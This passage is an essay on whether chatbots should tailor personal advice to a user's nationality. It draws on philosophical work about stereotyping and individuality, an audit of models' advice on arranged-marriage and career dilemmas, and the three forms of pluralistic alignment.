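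Beeghly objects to both accounts. If Fatima ignores relevant information about a cup in her cupboard, she fails to treat the cup as an individual in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, but she doesn't wrong it. His account must therefore also explain why people deserve such care. Beeghly also imagines a man on a bus who sees gay protesters and thinks of them in terms of a hateful stereotype. He has no personal information about them and may believe that they chose freely, so he can satisfy both accounts while doing something plainly wrong. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and only when combined with deeper objections such as disrespect. It would likewise be wrong for a chatbot to apply a degrading stereotype to a user's nationality, even if the user had said nothing else about themselves.

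Personal evidence also depends on generalizations. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) raises this challenge with the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie". We infer that the two are a couple because usually only couples talk that way. A chatbot also relies on patterns among people when it infers from "I feel suffocated" that a user wants to leave her degree program.

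In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen distinguish between inferences from group membership by asking whether the evidence tracks a person's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause her to act. A father with a sick child may approach someone in a white coat in an emergency room, because being a doctor plausibly explains both wearing the coat and helping sick children. An admissions officer who rejects an applicant because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate has no such explanation linking the name to crime. Nationality is a harder case, because growing up somewhere can shape what a person wants, but the country's average doesn't show whether it did so for her.

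Munch and Knudsen also describe the opposite mistake. In one of their cases, two students apply together to a college that teaches in teams, and the admissions officer scores them separately and ignores their joint letter. He wrongs them by failing to treat them as members of a group. Families can also act jointly. If a user writes, "We are trying to decide who will look after my father," a chatbot that answers only about her personal goals overlooks that she and her relatives are deciding together. She has said this, so the chatbot doesn't need to infer it from her country.

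Whether the third premise holds depends on how a chatbot is built. A model neglects the evidence a user gives about herself if it keeps returning to a national average, but not if it starts with that average and revises it as she talks. Developers also have less excuse than people often do, because a chatbot can usually ask the user. Beeghly imagines a lunch-counter employee who could lose his job if he stopped to learn about a customer whom his employer wants turned away, so that information isn't reasonably available to him.

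### Is ignoring culture neutral?

The argument for considering a user's country starts from the fact that advice about family or marriage always favors some values over others. A model that ignores the country will most likely take its values from its training. If many users don't share those values, ignoring culture imposes the values on them.

There is good evidence that models lean toward secular values and personal autonomy by default. Nearly all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in English favored secular and self-expressive answers. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, one of the two rating models gave the advice an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for personal autonomy, its highest average on any dimension. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a model fails people who don't share its outlook if nobody can steer it away from that outlook.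 Even an account based on respect for individuals leaves room for this concern, since Eidelson argues that respect can sometimes require inferences from race.

This is a strong argument against treating the default as neutral, but only a weak one for replacing it with a country's average, which also imposes values, though on a smaller population. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model risks stereotyping if it defaults to the values typical of a user's country, and risks treating different cultures as the same if it ignores the country.

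The word "autonomy" can also mean either leaving a decision to the user or urging her to choose independence, and the two are easy to confuse. A daughter who considers her options and then follows her parents' wishes has made her own choice. A chatbot can leave that decision to her without treating independence as the better option.

### Who decides what a culture values?

Adapting to "the user's culture" assumes that someone can state what that culture values. In a 2000 essay, the philosopher Uma Narayan criticizes what she calls the "package picture" of cultures, in which each culture is sealed off from the others and has its own fixed values and practices. She argues that cultures have always changed and borrowed from one another, and that powerful members often decide which changes are compatible with tradition. They may reject others, such as women's demands for equality, as Western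 imports.

The political theorist Anne Phillips makes a related criticism in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007). She argues that people from minority or non-Western cultures are often described as if their culture dictated what they do, while people from the majority are described as making choices. A chatbot would make the same error if it attributed a Japanese daughter's obedience to her culture and an American daughter's to affection for her parents. Phillips still defends multicultural policies, but bases them on the claims of individuals, not cultures.

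Both arguments are compatible with countries having different averages, since a defender of national averages can accept that cultures change and that their members disagree. But they undermine using a survey result to claim what "Indian culture" requires of a particular woman, especially if the claim favors the people who already have power over her. Susan Moller Okin warned in 1997 that protecting a group's customs can strengthen men's control over women within the group.

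Assuming that a user shares their country's majority view would harm dissenters and minorities even where nearly everyone agrees. In the Pew survey, 96% of Indonesians said that belief in God is necessary to be moral. The remaining 4% would amount to several million adults. A model that assumes the majority's view will seldom be wrong about a random Indonesian, but it will misjudge an Indonesian atheist who asks how to talk to her parents about religion.

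### An arranged marriage and a career

Two of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas show how much depends on what the user has already said. In the first, the user's family has found them an educated, financially stable partner, but the user feels no emotional connection. The family says feelings grow after commitment and has already begun making plans.

The user hasn't objected to arranged marriage itself. They may welcome their family's help but think the match is wrong, want to choose a partner alone, or be afraid to refuse. The model can find out which by asking, but not from a national average. If the user is afraid, safety matters more than any value contrast. Advice to "follow your heart", a phrase Jeripity Venkata uses to illustrate what the models say, assumes that love should come before marriage, while advice to trust the family assumes the opposite.

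In the second dilemma, a woman has been married for six months. Her husband, with both families' support, expects her to leave her job and run the household. She writes, "I do not want to give up my career." A chatbot can learn almost nothing more about what she wants from her country's average. If it leaned toward telling her to resign because most people in her country would approve, it would be treating the opinions of people who disagree with her as evidence of her own. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives a similar example of an ambitious young woman who never considered leaving a job for her family and who complains to an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!"

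In both cases, a model can still use the user's country as information about her surroundings. It can help the model explain the law on divorce and consent to marriage, where someone under pressure can get help, or how families usually call off a match without a public quarrel. It can also suggest what relatives are likely to say, though the user will generally know her own relatives better.

The models in the audit went well beyond this. On the audit's five-point individualism scale, answers to the American version averaged 4.23. Adding "I am from India" to the same English text lowered the average to 3.05. The rating models were given the country, which may explain part of the drop, but the dilemmas were otherwise identical, including the woman's statement about her career.

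The choice of language had less consistent effects. Among users who named their country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. It's hard to see how both shifts could reflect what these users want.

### What people believe and what a model should advise

The women's-career dilemma also produced the audit's largest gap between a topic's advice and supposed local values, +1.85 points. That number means little, because the benchmark was the World Values Survey question about confidence in universities. Even a perfect benchmark would have measured only how far the advice was from what people in a country believe, not whether the advice was bad.

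PLURAL turns survey answers into preference pairs, so it depends on a link between what respondents believe and what an AI should recommend. Agarwal and colleagues left out survey questions about how the world is, reasoning that the answers don't specify what an AI should recommend. But a respondent's belief about what people ought to do doesn't specify that either. A survey can record that a respondent thinks men should have more right to jobs than women, but this doesn't settle whether a model should advise an employer to act on that belief.

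Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method generates data that justify bribery or giving men more right to jobs than women if a respondent strongly held those views. They leave it to others to decide how to handle such data. Training on the data hardly changed the models' average match with countries' scores for gender equality. The researchers suggest that the models' existing safety training may have limited the change, and ask whether a closer match would count as faithful representation or as reproducing harmful bias.

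The answer depends partly on what the user asks. If she asks how many people in her country think men have more right to a job than women, the model should give her the figure without softening it. If she wants to know how her in-laws may argue, it can explain their likely reasons. If she asks whether she should resign, their opinion matters because of its consequences for her, such as a quarrel or the loss of help with children, but being common doesn't give it authority over her. And if an employer asks whether to prefer a man for a job, the women who could lose out aren't part of the conversation and haven't agreed to that preference.

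The survey would settle the matter if moral relativism were true, meaning that whatever a society approves of is right in that society. A well-known objection is that this makes people who campaign against a majority's view wrong by definition until they win. Another is that it leaves open which society counts for someone who belongs to a country, a religious minority and a profession, each with a different majority view.

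Developers who reject relativism must decide which views a model may endorse, and their own views may be parochial. Asking more people doesn't remove the problem, because someone must still choose whom to ask, and that choice can affect the results. In the American and German ratings of gender-related answers that Ali and colleagues collected, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel's argument that the main task is to find fair processes for deciding whose values count. A national average is a poor substitute for such a process, because survey respondents were describing their own opinions, not voting on what a chatbot should tell other people.

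### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of applying one standard to everyone. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms, and country data has a different role in each.

| Form | What the model does | What country data can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the whole range of reasonable views | Views the model would otherwise miss, and how common they are |
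| Steerable pluralism | Reflects a perspective that someone specifies | A weak first guess, or a portrait of a country for a user who requests one |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a population does | The target itself, including the full spread of answers |

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. It suits the arranged-marriage dilemma well, because a model can explain both the view that affection should come before marriage and the view that it can grow after the wedding, then let the user judge. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A developer who polled only Americans might therefore leave out the view that affection can grow later.

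The same rule would admit the belief that men have more right to jobs than women, wherever enough people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add restrictions, such as for safety, but developers still have to make a moral decision when they choose those restrictions. They also warn of false balance, where a model presents a badly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help.

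Researchers have rarely tried to have models present the range of views within a country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism they pursued and the people they used as a reference. Seven papers steered models toward countries or regions, and ten matched models to the distributions of views there. Some papers did both, but none presented the range of views within a country.

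Steerable pluralism includes most cultural prompting, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adaptation to particular cultures as one of its popular uses. Much depends on who chooses the perspective. A user who merely mentions Korea hasn't chosen one in the way that a novelist who asks for a conservative Korean grandfather has. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can obscure differences among the people they describe. For personal advice, it is therefore safer for a model to rely on what the user says she values. It can use country data where she hasn't said, giving that data less weight as she says more.

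Distributional pluralism is the right aim for a model that simulates a survey, because the simulation is meant to represent a population, but it makes little sense for advice. If 70% of a country favors putting family first, a model that matched the population would give that advice to a random 70% of users. Its advice would fit a user's own view only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the same user might get opposite answers on different days. Always siding with the majority would raise the figure to 70%, but the other 30% of users would always get advice that goes against their view. Matching a population also means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, as Sorensen and colleagues point out.

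Even in a simulation, matching the national total isn't a sufficient test. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men in a country think a wife should keep her job if she wants to, and a model reverses the two figures. If there are as many women as men, the total is 50% for both the country and the model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* uses the same arithmetic to show that a model can match a population perfectly while making large errors about every group in it.
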